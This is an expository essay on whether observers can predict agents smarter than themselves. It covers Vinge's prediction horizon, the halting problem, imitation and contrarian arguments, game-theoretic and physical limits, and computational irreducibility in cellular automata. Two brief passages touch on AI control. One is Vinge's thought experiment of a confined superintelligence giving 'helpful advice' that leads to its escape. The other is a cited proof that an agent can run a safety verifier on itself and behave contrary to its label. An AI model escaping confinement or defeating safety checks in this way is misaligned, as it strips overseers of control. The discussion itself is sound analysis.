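# Predicting Agents Smarter Than Us: Computational Irreducibility, Unforeseeable Actions and Foreseeable Outcomes

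## Vinge's prediction horizon and the kinds of prediction at stake

Writers disagree about how much an observer can predict about an agent more intelligent than the observer. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Some argue that the observer can predict almost nothing, either because of the gap in intelligence or because of general limits on what anyone can compute ahead of time. Others reply that a great deal stays predictable, often including the result the agent will bring about. People on both sides use "predict" in several senses, and much of the dispute depends on which one they mean.

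Much of the later debate goes back to Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and then left to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He ran into the problem while trying to write a story. In the introduction excerpted in Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, as a high-school senior, he planned a tale about the first man with a direct link from his mind to a computer. In the plot, experiments on chimpanzees came first, and his younger sister told him that everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull. He wrote the chimpanzee story first and sold it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. When he later tried something like the human story, Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, as Vinge remembered it, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

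Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) dismisses Campbell's reason as silly, since his own magazine had described space travel decades before NASA. But a writer can send a character to the Moon without knowing how to build the engine, whereas any plan that a superintelligent character explains on the page is one the writer had to think of first. The writer can spend a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, or arrange the plot so that the character's guesses turn out right, but he still can't print a better idea than he is able to have.

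### What Vinge said nobody could foresee

Vinge turned the writer's difficulty into a claim about history. In *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". This is the earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the full argument, using "singularity" for the point at which technology produces such intelligence and "our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but by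 1993 even interplanetary empires seemed to lie behind the wall. He had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event.

Despite his metaphor of a wall, Vinge was willing to forecast the arrival of superhuman intelligence, the routes to it and the unemployment on the way. He thought nobody could foresee the course of events once minds better than ours drive progress, because "the creative impetus would not be from us", as he put it in a 2001 interview in *Locus* (also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction). The claim also depends on the kind of superiority. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster, which a writer with a month to spare can imitate. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the quality of thought. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might still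 not reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

Vinge also sometimes made predictions beyond his own prediction horizon. To argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to an escape. Vinge doesn't say what the advice would be. His argument is no weaker for making an outcome prediction (what state of affairs an agent's steps will lead to) without an action prediction (what those steps will be).

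### The replies of 1998

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would hold, in a comment quoted at length in *Unpredictability of AI* by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019). Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he expected economic rationality to make parts of their behaviour predictable. And since people will create these minds, people can influence what the minds value. He suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, working out for each value which state of the world contains the most of it, and predicting that the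 world will settle into one of those states.

That last forecast holds only if the designers succeed in giving the machine the values they intended, which is a strong assumption. Bostrom recognized this and acknowledged that an accident could produce something else. He also saw that someone who knew the value might still find it hard to compute which arrangement of matter has the most of it. His sharper point was that if the strong claim is true, and nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, then nobody has grounds for preferring one way of getting there to another.

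The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that a prediction need not be certain. Anyone with grounds for giving different futures unequal probabilities is already predicting, and by that standard he found it ridiculous to claim that no useful predictions were possible. He proposed starting with what physical law rules out. For example, if relativity is right, no agent, however clever, will send a signal faster than light. He wasn't sure whether anyone could say as much about future political and economic institutions.

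Hanson argued against the idea that minds form a ladder on which no creature can understand those above it. He said a goldfish fails to understand people because it grasps nothing abstract, whereas a mind with general language and abstraction can understand higher minds at least in outline. In the open debate that followed, Hal Finney (1998) accepted the ladder for the sake of argument. He wrote that even if people are like ants compared to these intelligences, ants can predict some aspects of what humans do.

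Vinge conceded much in his answers. He wrote that he had partly meant a "prediction horizon", a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, and that he had never meant that anything becomes infinite. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no intelligence could attain. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that still favoured the strong version. He was ready to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge's milder claim is plausible, but it leaves open which things become harder to foresee and by how much.

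### Four things to predict

Suppose a tenant who knows nothing about locks has lost her keys and calls a locksmith. She can only guess at his exact actions, such as which pin he will lift first, or whether he will pick the lock at all rather than slip the latch with a strip of plastic. But she will be very confident about the outcome, that the door will be open within the hour. She may be just as confident that he won't break a window. This is a general property of his conduct, of the form "never does X", and it covers every step he takes without identifying any of them. She might also learn from the firm's records that its locksmiths open nine locks in ten without drilling. This is a statistical tendency, which holds over many jobs but doesn't determine whether he will drill this lock.

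These kinds of prediction are more independent than one might expect. A tenant can know that a locksmith will open her door without knowing whether he will use a drill. She can also know that he won't break a window without knowing whether he will open the door, since a locksmith asleep in his van does neither. The dependence is mostly one-way: if she could foresee every movement of his hands, and knew how the lock responds, she could work out the rest. So a proof that she can't foresee the movements would not show that she can't foresee the open door, the unbroken window or the firm's success rate. Yampolskiy, who argues that the actions of a superintelligence are unpredictable, grants that they can still be analysed statistically with better-than-random results.

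Among the 1998 replies, Bostrom's colonisation wave is an outcome, and Nielsen's ban on faster-than-light signals is a general property. None of the critics offered to predict a superintelligence's next move. Vinge's argument for a prediction horizon is strongest for that kind of prediction, and Campbell's letter was right about it.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

"Cannot be predicted" also has more than one meaning. Often it means that a particular observer with particular resources can't make the prediction. The tenant can't predict which pin the locksmith will set next, but a second locksmith who is watching might. Vinge's Principle is a claim of this kind, that an agent less capable in a domain cannot predict exactly what a more capable one will do there.

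"Cannot" may also mean that no algorithm gets the answer faster than the process itself does. Suppose the tenant has an identical lock, the tools and the skill, but the only way to find out how long the job takes is to work through the copy pin by pin (this isn't true of real locks). She would then learn the answer at about the moment the door opens. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, called this property of a process computational irreducibility.

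The most drastic meaning is that no algorithm gives the answer, however long it runs. Questions about the locksmith don't raise this difficulty if they have a deadline. The tenant can find out whether he will have the door open by six o'clock by waiting until six. Only a question without a deadline, such as whether he would *ever* open it given unlimited time, could be impossible for every algorithm to answer.

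A system can be unpredictable without involving chance. In a deterministic system, the present state and the rules together determine every later state. A lock is nearly deterministic, since the same key gives the same result each time, but a passer-by who hasn't measured the pins can't tell which key will fit. A deterministic process may also have no shortcut, in which case nobody can learn its outcome early, even though that outcome is fixed from the start. An algorithm for predicting a deterministic system up to a deadline always exists, because anyone who knows the state and the rules can step through them until then, but it may be far too slow to be useful.

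### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow without using judgement and that leads to an answer after finitely many steps. A universal computer is a single machine that can carry out any algorithm, given a description of it. Alan Turing designed one on paper in 1936, and ordinary laptops are universal computers except that their memory is limited. Since a program is text, one program can take another, or even itself, as input.

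The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It is the locksmith question without the deadline. No algorithm can solve it. Suppose an algorithm, H, could. We could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

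In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. In Yampolskiy's summary, no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs show it and others don't. For example, any program can be changed so that it prints nothing while it runs and then prints "window" as its last step. The changed program prints "window" if and only if the original halts. A general checker for "never prints 'window'" would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such checker.

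Both theorems show that no single method gives the right answer for *every* program. People can still find out a lot about particular programs. Programmers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels never do certain things. They can also write in a restricted language in which each loop runs a fixed number of times, so that every program stops, or accept a checker that sometimes outputs "don't know". Some programs remain hard to analyse. It is easy to write a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one, but knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. For any fixed list of consistent axioms, there are also programs that run for ever but cannot be proved from those axioms to do so.

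The theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A closed machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states, so within $2^n$ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it halts by simulating that many steps. But a single kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and $2^{8192}$ is about $10^{2466}$, so nobody will ever finish the simulation. The obstacles to predicting physical computers are the lack of a shortcut and the limits of the observer.

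Writers on AI sometimes overstate these theorems. Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian as writing that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed it to be fundamentally impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This is often false for a given algorithm. A mathematician can prove, for example, that a particular sorting program sorts every list without running it. Nor is running a program enough to show that it will never do something, since it might still do it after we stop watching.

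## Two arguments that no one can predict a smarter agent's actions

The theorems about halting apply to simple programs as much as to clever ones, so they don't show that being smarter makes an agent unpredictable. The usual argument for that claim is about copying.

### The imitation argument

Deep Blue was the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If a weak player knew exactly where it would move in any position, he could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. The example comes from Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page on a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI safety. Written out, the argument is:

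1. The observer plays chess worse than Deep Blue.
2. If he could tell in any position which move Deep Blue would make, he could make that move himself.
3. Anyone who makes Deep Blue's move in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. So there are positions in which he can't tell which move Deep Blue would make.

Yampolskiy applied the same idea to decisions of every kind. His proof works by contradiction:

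1. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
5. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. Hence no person can accurately predict its decisions.

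Both conclusions follow from their premises. What remains is whether the premises are true, and how much they cover.

Both arguments apply only to an observer who can predict the agent in any situation, which is much harder than predicting it on one occasion. A spy who has read a champion's notes for tonight's chess game may foresee the champion's first fifteen moves, but this won't make the spy a champion, because the spy's own opponents will play differently. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero didn't know what their systems would do on every turn. But grandmasters had prepared Deep Blue's opening book (a stored list of early moves), so its team could foresee many of its opening moves.

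A weak player can also predict Deep Blue's move by running a copy of the program on the same position. This doesn't refute the argument about chess, because a player who may consult the copy can play as well as Deep Blue. Arbital accordingly limits the claim to what someone can predict "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof has no such limit. It needs one, because a person could run a copy of a superintelligence and report its decisions without becoming any smarter.

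In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader asked whether a person could do the machine's calculations on paper. A person could in principle, but at one position a minute it would take about 380 years to work through the roughly 200 million positions Deep Blue could examine in a second. A copy of the program running on another computer must receive the same inputs as the original, and the two may still diverge if the program uses random numbers or stops searching when a clock runs out. Unless the copy runs on a faster machine, it also produces the move no earlier than the original.

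Yampolskiy's step from "makes the same decisions" to "is as smart" holds only if the decisions cover every domain and "smart" refers to performance. Someone who could foresee every chess move of a superintelligence would be as good as it is at chess, but might still be hopeless at physics. A pupil who copies every answer from the cleverest girl in the class gets the same marks, but most people wouldn't call him as clever as she is. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed the proof in a table of theorems, marked it "not rigorous" and put a question mark after its definition of "superhuman".

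In some domains, no agent can play better than a competent human. Arbital restricts Vinge's Principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses, where an adult who knows the game can at least draw against any opponent. If the first player opens in a corner, the second player must take the centre to avoid a forced loss, so we can predict that reply from any competent opponent, however intelligent. The opening move is harder to predict because corner, edge and centre all lead to a draw with best play, and a perfect player has no reason to prefer one of them. An observer can therefore be as skilled as an agent and still fail to predict its move.

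The most important restriction is that the conclusion is about predicting *all* of an agent's decisions, so it implies only that an observer gets some of them wrong. Suppose an observer predicts each of a chess champion's 40 moves in a game with 95% accuracy, independently of the others. His chance of getting all 40 right is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, although on average he gets only two wrong. He would need about 98.3% accuracy on each move to have an even chance of getting them all right.

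If he played the moves he predicted, he would depart from the champion's choice about twice a game. He would play like a champion if those two moves were as good as the champion's, but if one of them lost his queen, he would probably lose the game despite predicting 95% of the moves correctly. A gap in skill therefore sets no definite limit on how accurate an observer's predictions can be. His errors only have to be bad enough, taken together, to account for the gap.

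Yampolskiy doesn't claim more than this when he is careful. The 2020 journal version of his paper is subtitled *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent*. He grants that statistical analysis can do better than chance, but describes unpredictability as a general limit on how well such analysis can perform, and he expects the limit to be tightest for generally intelligent systems in novel domains. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and they leave open how much predictability would be enough.

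To measure unpredictability, Yampolskiy proposes Bayesian surprise, which is the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If $P(h)$ is the probability she gave to a hypothesis $h$ before she saw the data $d$, and $P(h \mid d)$ the probability she gives it afterwards, the usual formula is

$$S = \sum_h P(h \mid d)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid d)}{P(h)}.$$

Suppose she thinks a chess program is equally likely to be bold, sacrificing a piece in 80% of games, or cautious, sacrificing one in 20%. If she sees a sacrifice, her probability that the program is bold rises from 50% to 80%, and the surprise is about 0.28 bits.

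Bayesian surprise measures how much an observer learns, but Yampolskiy needs a measure of how well she predicts. Someone certain that a coin is fair never changes her mind about it, so each toss gives her a Bayesian surprise of zero, even though she can't predict how it will land. An observer who was sure that a superintelligence's moves would always look random to her would also have a Bayesian surprise of zero and be unable to predict the moves. The share of moves she predicts correctly would be a better guide. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and agent. He offers no measurements to support this, and it can't hold for every task, since a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would surprise us no more than a bright ten-year-old would.

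### The contrarian argument

An agent can also thwart its predictors without being smarter than they are. For example, a forecaster might have to register whether a lamp will be lit at noon by pressing one of two buttons on it, "lit" or "dark". If she presses "lit", the lamp stays dark, and if she presses "dark", it lights up. She can't register a correct forecast, even though the lamp is fully deterministic. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael concludes that determinism alone doesn't prevent anyone from building such devices. But once the forecaster has pressed "lit", she knows the lamp will be dark and can correctly write that in her notebook. She can even control the lamp by registering the opposite of what she wants.

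Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that the notebook doesn't always help. He started from predictions that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's prediction that Thomas Dewey would win the 1948 American presidential election. Scriven noticed that a prediction can defeat itself without being announced. When an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record, the driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. An agent with enough information could even work out a prediction that the predictor had kept secret.

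Scriven's argument concerns a predictor and a contrarian (his word is "contrapredictive") who meets three conditions. The contrarian chooses rationally among at least two options that he really could take. He gains more from surprising the predictor than he could lose by taking his worst option instead of his best. He also knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what it implies before he chooses.

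Suppose that the predictor's information is true and implies that the contrarian will turn left. The contrarian works this out and turns right. The information therefore implied something false, so it can't all have been true. So true information never implies any prediction of what this contrarian will do. Scriven counted secret predictions as predictions, but not "unmakable" ones.

Reversing his prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the contrarian reproduces whatever the predictor settles on, after any number of reversals.

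The condition about gains is strong, and most agents with goals don't meet it most of the time. Suppose a diner prefers fish to pasta by 3 points on some scale, and surprising his sister is worth 5 points to him. If she tells him she predicts fish, he orders pasta. If surprising her were worth only 1 point, he would order fish even after hearing her prediction. Similarly, a chess program built to win won't throw a game because a commentator has said that it will win. Poker and war are different, since an opponent who foresees a move can exploit it.

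Secrecy does work if the predictor knows something that the contrarian doesn't realize the predictor knows. Scriven advised a predictor with such data to save it for a very large gain, because once he acts on it, the contrarian may notice and revise his estimate of what the predictor knows. A third person watching both may also succeed, as long as the contrarian isn't trying to refute her too. He can't refute everybody when he has only two options, because if one forecaster says left and another says right, one of them will be correct.

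In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the contrarian both have time to finish calculating. If the predictor runs out of time, his failure shows only that he was too slow. The contrarian needs time because he has to reproduce the prediction before he can violate it. But the predictor must take account of all the contrarian's calculations, and the contrarian must reproduce all the predictor's, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to.

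Suppose the predictor can carry out $p$ steps of calculation and the contrarian $c$. If neither has a shortcut, and each has to go through all the other's steps plus at least one of his own, then the predictor finishes only if $p \geq c + 1$ and the contrarian only if $c \geq p + 1$. Both conditions can't hold, so at most one of them can finish. Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe that both could ever finish, and they regarded Scriven's conclusion as a good reason to doubt it, but they didn't claim to prove that every case is like this one. If only the predictor finishes, his prediction is correct, but if he doesn't finish, he can only guess.

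The contrarian might have no deadline and simply wait until he has worked out the prediction. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then take as long as he liked, too. Unless both can finish, neither ever stops calculating, and Lewis and Richardson wouldn't grant that anyone can calculate forever, even in principle.

They conceded that for any predictor there could be a contrarian he can't predict. It doesn't follow that a single contrarian can defeat every predictor. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

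*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm which labels every AI agent "safe" or "unsafe" gets some agent wrong. As in the halting proof, the agent runs the algorithm on itself and then behaves contrary to the label. This result goes beyond predicting actions, because "never makes an unsafe request" is a general property of an agent's conduct. But the agent has to contain the algorithm and run it to the end, so the construction doesn't work against an algorithm that is too large or too slow for the agent to run.

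### Public forecasts that come true

Lewis and Richardson's reply applies only when the contrarian has to calculate the prediction himself. If someone tells him the prediction, he can do the opposite almost immediately. Even so, a published forecast can sometimes be right after everyone has reacted to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued this in 1954, as did the social scientist Herbert Simon, who used elections as his example.

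Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, and that she loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, because some people like to back an underdog. If a pollster announces $p$ per cent, her actual share is

$$f(p) = 60 - \tfrac{1}{4}(p - 50).$$

If he announces 60%, he is wrong because she gets 57.5%, but if he announces 58%, she loses two points and gets 58%. A value where $f(p) = p$ is called a fixed point. If a small change in the forecast never makes the actual share jump, there is at least one fixed point, because a continuous curve that stays between 0 and 100 has to meet the line $y = p$.

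Scriven objected that real voters may react abruptly to a small change in the forecast. Suppose that the candidate has 60% support, but 15% of the electorate would desert her if a forecast showed her winning. Any forecast above 50% would then give her 45%, and any other would leave her with 60%, so no forecast could be correct. If only 5% deserted her, a forecast of 55% would come true. Scriven added that Simon's pollster relies on knowing how people would have voted without a forecast and how they react to forecasts, which the voters themselves don't know. A single contrarian voter with the money to run his own poll could spoil an exact prediction.

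A contrarian with two options has no fixed point, because he turns right if the prediction is "left" and left if it is "right". The predictor might announce a probability instead. Scriven replied that if the forecast is that the contrarian will choose a certain way $r$ per cent of the time, he can choose it $100 - r$ per cent of the time. This fails when the forecast is 50%, which would then come true. To refute every forecast, his probability of turning left has to jump at some point as the forecast changes. For example, he could always turn left when the forecast gives left a probability of 50% or less, and always turn right otherwise.

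### Rational opponents and embedded predictors

Ordinary opponents can end up in the contrarian's situation even if they don't care about being surprising. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Player A wins a dollar from player B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't. The game has only one Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own), in which both players choose at random with equal probability. Each player can then correctly forecast the probabilities of the other's choices, but not the next choice itself.

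Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that even this can fail when players don't know each other's tastes. In their example, A and B each show one side of a coin once a day. If both show heads, B buys A an ice-cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these things.

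Suppose for now that both think only about the current round. If A expects tails, he plays tails. If B is a good predictor, she expects this and plays heads, and A's forecast was wrong. So they can both forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But a strictly rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Say that after ten rounds B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. For her to randomise, her tastes must satisfy

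$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}),$$

where $u$ is the value she puts on each result. Her tastes could have been anything within some range, and she could have reached only finitely many different forecasts by then, so the probability that the two sides are exactly equal is zero. Somebody is therefore making a bad forecast.

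Foster and Young proved that this also happens to players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and in every equilibrium each player has some chance of taking each action. A small random amount, drawn once before play begins, shifts each payoff, and each player knows only his own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, give later rounds less weight than earlier ones, and learn only by watching each other's moves. For almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. According to the published abstract, his forecast probabilities differ substantially from the true ones "a positive fraction of the time", though not necessarily always. Young later called the result an "uncertainty principle for strategic interactions" in *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning*.

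The theorem is about opponents who are equally rational, not about a gap in intelligence. The proof fails if the players can inspect each other's payoffs, or if they sometimes randomise between options that are only nearly equal in value. The theorem also doesn't apply to spectators. Foster and Young point out that if each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far, the long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium. A spectator could forecast those frequencies well, while the players went on misjudging each other from day to day.

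The physicist David Wolpert found a limit that doesn't depend on rationality or conflict. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats anything that predicts, observes or remembers as an "inference device", which someone sets up to answer a yes-or-no question about the universe. The device is part of the universe, so it can be asked about its own answer. If the question is whether its answer will be "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Every device therefore has at least one question that it can't answer correctly, whatever the laws of physics and however great its computing power, though that question may not be one that anybody would want to ask. In this limited sense, Wolpert concludes, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that sufficient knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction of the future. A second device may be able to answer the question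 that the first can't, but *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) shows that two devices can't each infer everything about the other's answers if people can set them up independently.

### What each argument excludes, and for whom

The imitation argument implies that an observer who is less capable than the agent in a hard domain, and has no copy of the agent to run, cannot predict every one of the agent's exact actions across all the situations the domain can produce. She could still be right about most moves.

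The contrarian argument can rule out any kind of prediction, including outcome prediction, but only if the agent learns the predictor's answer, or can work it out in time, and cares more about refuting that answer than about which option it takes. Foster and Young's theorem shows that when two rational opponents know each other only through play, at least one of them cannot dependably forecast the other's next move, even as probabilities. Wolpert's theorem shows that for each device there is at least one question it cannot answer correctly. None of these results prevents a spectator who keeps her forecast to herself from predicting who will win.

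## What computational irreducibility is and how much of it has been proved

Even if a forecaster keeps her prediction to herself, she can be too slow to make it in time. A computationally irreducible process has no shortcut, so however clever she is, she can learn its result only by doing about as much work as the process does. Stephen Wolfram believes that many processes are like this, including some with very simple rules.

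### Rule 30 and Rule 90

Wolfram's standard examples are one-dimensional cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, following a rule that sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of 0s and 1s, and a rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ "elementary" rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing out the eight results in a fixed order and reading them as a binary number.

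Rule 30 is

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left XOR (centre OR right)},$$

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Start with a single 1 in an endless row of 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1, the 1 itself becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1, and the cell to its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. So the next row is 111. The middle cell of that row now has a 1 on either side, and it becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. Carrying on by hand gives

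```
   1
  111
 11001
1101111
```

Read from the top, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, counted 500,025,038 ones among its first billion cells, which is 25,038 more than half. That is not unusual, since a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically miss an even split by about 16,000.

Rule 90 looks hardly any different on paper: the new cell is left XOR right. From a single 1 it gives 1, 101, 10001, 1010101. This is Pascal's triangle with each odd number replaced by 1 and each even number by 0, because XOR is addition that only keeps track of odd and even. If we call the starting row "row 0", the cell $x$ places to the right of the centre in row $n$ is

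$$\binom{n}{(n+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

when $n + x$ is even, and 0 otherwise. We don't have to calculate the binomial coefficient, either. $\binom{n}{k}$ is odd exactly when, with both numbers in binary, $k$ has 1s only in places where $n$ has them.

For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre in row 1,000,000, $k$ is 524,288, or $2^{19}$, which is a 1 followed by nineteen 0s in binary. A million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which also has a 1 in the $2^{19}$ place, so the cell is 1. We compared twenty digits instead of filling in a triangle of about a trillion cells. For a more complicated starting row, we can do the same for each 1 in it and combine the results with XOR.

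### Wolfram's claim and the principle behind it

Nobody knows a comparable trick for Rule 30, and Wolfram thinks there isn't one. He sorted automata into four classes by how they behave. Those in class 1 settle into an unchanging state, and those in class 2 settle into repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 looks random, and class 4 produces small structures that travel across a regular background and collide. After many computer experiments, he conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that the only way to predict an irreducible system is to carry out "as many steps of computation" as the system does. In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes this sentence and complains that Wolfram neither makes "as many steps" precise nor gives a formal proof.

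Looking random is poor evidence of irreducibility. Rule 90, which Tabatabaei Ghomi gives as an example of a class 3 rule, looks random from a random starting row but has the shortcut described above.

Wolfram derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. His 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?* (Wolfram Institute) summarizes the argument. A system computes its own behaviour by following its rules, and anyone who predicts it must compute too. According to the principle, these computations are at most equivalent in sophistication, so the predictor can't systematically jump ahead of the system.

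The principle is a conjecture. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, its main claim is that any process that doesn't settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation if set up correctly. Mathematicians have proved universality for only a few automata. Wolfram's 2002 wording exempted behaviour that is "obviously simple", which allows Rule 90 as an exception but makes the principle harder to test.

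Even if the principle were true, it would not be enough to prove computational irreducibility. Equal sophistication doesn't imply equal speed, because two universal computers can compute the same things while one takes a thousand steps and the other a billion. Universality also describes only what a system can do from the right starting point. Rule 110 is universal, but if it starts from a row of 0s, the row never changes.

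In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column. Does it ever become periodic? Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run? Does computing the $n$th cell take at least order $n$ effort? In May 2026 Elementary CA Zoo, an anonymous website, still described all three as unproven.

Even a "yes" to the question about effort would leave room for large shortcuts. Filling in the triangle down to row $n$ takes about $n^2$ cell updates. A method that needed $10n$ steps would still be consistent with a "yes", but at row one million it would take ten million steps instead of a trillion. Order $n$ is the natural standard only if updating a whole row counts as one step.

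### What mathematicians have proved

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some tasks have no large speed-up. Their result, now called the time hierarchy theorem, implies, for example, that programs can solve some yes-or-no problems in $n^3$ steps, where $n$ is the number of symbols in the input, but that no program can solve those problems in $n^2$ steps.

The proof is the halting argument with a time limit. Write a program, D, that takes the text of any program, runs that program on its own text, and outputs the opposite of its answer. D stops after $n^3$ steps in all, and outputs "no" if it hasn't got an answer by then. Now suppose some program Q gives the same outputs as D but needs only $n^2$ steps. If we feed Q's text to D, then D has time to see Q's answer and contradict it, so Q and D differ after all. (If Q is so short that D's bookkeeping uses up the spare time,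 we can add blank lines to Q until $n$ is large enough.)

*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes how the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this method to decision-makers. He showed that any general procedure for working out what a given decision-maker will decide within time T must sometimes take longer than T. But the theorem doesn't show that Rule 30 or a brain is one of the hard cases, which could all be as contrived as D.

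Mathematicians have proved more about Rule 110 than about any other elementary rule. It changes a 0 to a 1 if the cell on its right is 1, and changes a 1 to a 0 if both neighbours are 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how to encode any Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) and its data in a starting row. The row has a central pattern with a different repeating pattern on each side, and the encoding uses all three. The proof uses cyclic tag systems, which delete the first symbol of a string at each step and sometimes add symbols to its end. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Cook had to show that some cyclic tag system is universal and that Rule 110 can imitate it.

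Cook's original construction seemed to need exponential time. In *P-completeness of cellular automaton Rule 110* (2006), Turlough Neary and Damien Woods cut this to polynomial time, so the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the original number, such as its square. This let them prove that predicting a given cell of Rule 110 after $t$ steps is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation, so a very fast parallel method for it would give very fast parallel methods for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist. If they are right, even a huge number of processors working in parallel can't reduce Rule 110's $t$ steps to something like $(\log t)^2$ for every starting row.

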